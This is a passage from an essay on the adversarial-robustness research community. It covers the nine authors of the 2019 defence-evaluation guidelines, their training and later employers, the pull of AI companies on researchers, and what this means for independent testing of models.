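However, Papernot and colleagues promised too much when they told researchers that high accuracy against the library's attacks could assure them that a model was robust. Their example of a properly reported result was 97.9% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method at a limit of 0.3. Readers could repeat the experiment from that description, but a defence that merely masks its gradients could produce the same number, because the attack takes only one step.

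Five of the library's contributors soon co-wrote a much stricter guide to evaluating defences. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warned that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough. Jonas Rauber of Tübingen, one of the five, also developed Foolbox, a second library of attacks. Shared software made results comparable, but it did not study a particular defence and adapt the attack to it. That practice, which came from security, spread through people and papers.

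### The nine authors of the 2019 guidelines

The guidelines list their authors' employers as of February 2019, which gives a small test of how mixed the field had become. The table adds each author's doctorate, including those finished later, and latest known employer.

| Author | Field of doctorate | Employer in February 2019 | Latest known employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Security | Google Brain | Anthropic |
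| Anish Athalye | Systems and security | MIT | Cleanlab, now part of Handshake |
| Nicolas Papernot | Security | Google Brain | University of Toronto, with some time at Google DeepMind |
| Wieland Brendel | Computational neuroscience | University of Tübingen | Max Planck and ELLIS institutes, Tübingen |
| Jonas Rauber | Machine learning | University of Tübingen | Unclear |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Machine learning | MIT | Probably OpenAI |
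| Ian Goodfellow | Machine learning | Google Brain | DeepMind (joined 2022) |
| Aleksander Mądry | Algorithms | MIT | OpenAI, on leave from MIT |
| Alexey Kurakin | Unclear | Google Brain | Unclear |

Three of the nine researchers trained in security, three in machine learning and two elsewhere. In 2019, four worked for the same company and five for universities. Among the seven whose later employer is known, the number working for companies rose from three to five, as Athalye, Tsipras and Mądry left universities for industry and Papernot left industry for a university.

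The bibliography *Dimitris Tsipras* lists OpenAI's 2024 description of its o1 model among Tsipras's papers, which suggests that he worked there but doesn't prove it. Goodfellow left Google for Apple within weeks of the guidelines' publication. He resigned in 2022 because Apple refused to let staff keep working remotely full time, and then joined DeepMind, according to *Apple Machine Learning Director Who Left Over Office Return Policy Joins Google* (2022). He may have moved since. In January 2026, Handshake bought Cleanlab, which Athalye had co-founded, according to Northcutt's *Letter from the CEO* (2026).

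The labels for doctorates also obscure how similar their subjects were. Carlini, Papernot, Tsipras and Rauber all wrote their theses on attacks against learning systems or defences against them. The first two differ from the others mainly in their supervisors' fields, and Tsipras's supervisor, Mądry, had come from algorithms. Students like these could already train in adversarial robustness, so they did not have to move between fields to study it.

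Nine people are enough to show that researchers with different training agreed on a common standard, but not how often researchers change fields, because people who write guidelines for a whole subject are unusually prominent and well connected. Even if the seven with known employers were a random sample, finding five in industry would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 29% to 96%. A better count would take everyone who published a robustness paper at the main conferences of either field and check how many had previously published in the other. It would also need a control group, since people in other parts of machine learning have moved to companies too.

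### The pull of the companies

In 2025 Carlini joined Anthropic instead of starting a security nonprofit, for which he had potential funders. He had also briefly considered a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he studies the security of large models, and a company that trains them can change a model before releasing it. He also thought he was better at building things than at supervising others, and leaving a job is easier than closing a nonprofit. He planned to stay for a year, but Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, still described him as working at Anthropic in April 2026.

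Access to models matters especially in this subject because the strictest test of a defence gives the attacker the model's parameters, and for most leading commercial models only the company can provide those. Companies also attract researchers with their computing power. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gave Stanford $100,000 for security research by Boneh and Tramèr, and later recommended $330,792 over three years for Tsipras's work on robustness. That is about $110,000 a year, which can support a young researcher but not pay for training a large language model. Companies usually pay better than universities too, although Carlini does not list pay among his reasons.

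Fortune (2026) reported estimates from the data firm Zeki that Anthropic hired 22 research and advanced engineering staff in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These estimates cover all technical specialities and do not show how many recruits came from universities.

### What happens to independent testing

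Researchers inside a company can test a model earlier and more thoroughly than outsiders can, but the company may decide whether they can publish the results. Carlini left DeepMind because getting papers approved had become much harder. He blamed the leadership, not his colleagues, and wrote that he had published his recent papers only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He gave no details about particular papers, so readers can't judge whether the company had good reasons to object. But his account does suggest that publication lists are a poor guide to the problem, since his own showed no sign of it and a less famous employee might have given up.

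He expected better at Anthropic, where he believed managers wanted to publish safety research and keep private only their methods for training models and building products. He also admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances. Assurances that depended on his reputation would do little to protect a junior colleague who found an embarrassing flaw.

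Competition between companies provides some outside scrutiny. Carlini was still at Google when he and others got ChatGPT, a rival's product, to reproduce its training data. OpenAI could not stop them from publishing, but the researchers were limited to the queries that any customer could send. A rival's employees also have a commercial interest in the result, so someone without that interest needs to check their findings.

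Universities can test companies' models if enough people with the right skills stay in academia. Tramèr and Papernot have kept academic posts, though Papernot still spends some of his time at Google DeepMind, according to the University of Toronto. Part-time industry jobs let academics study systems they otherwise couldn't, but they also mean that some of the people best able to test a company's models have worked for it or still do.
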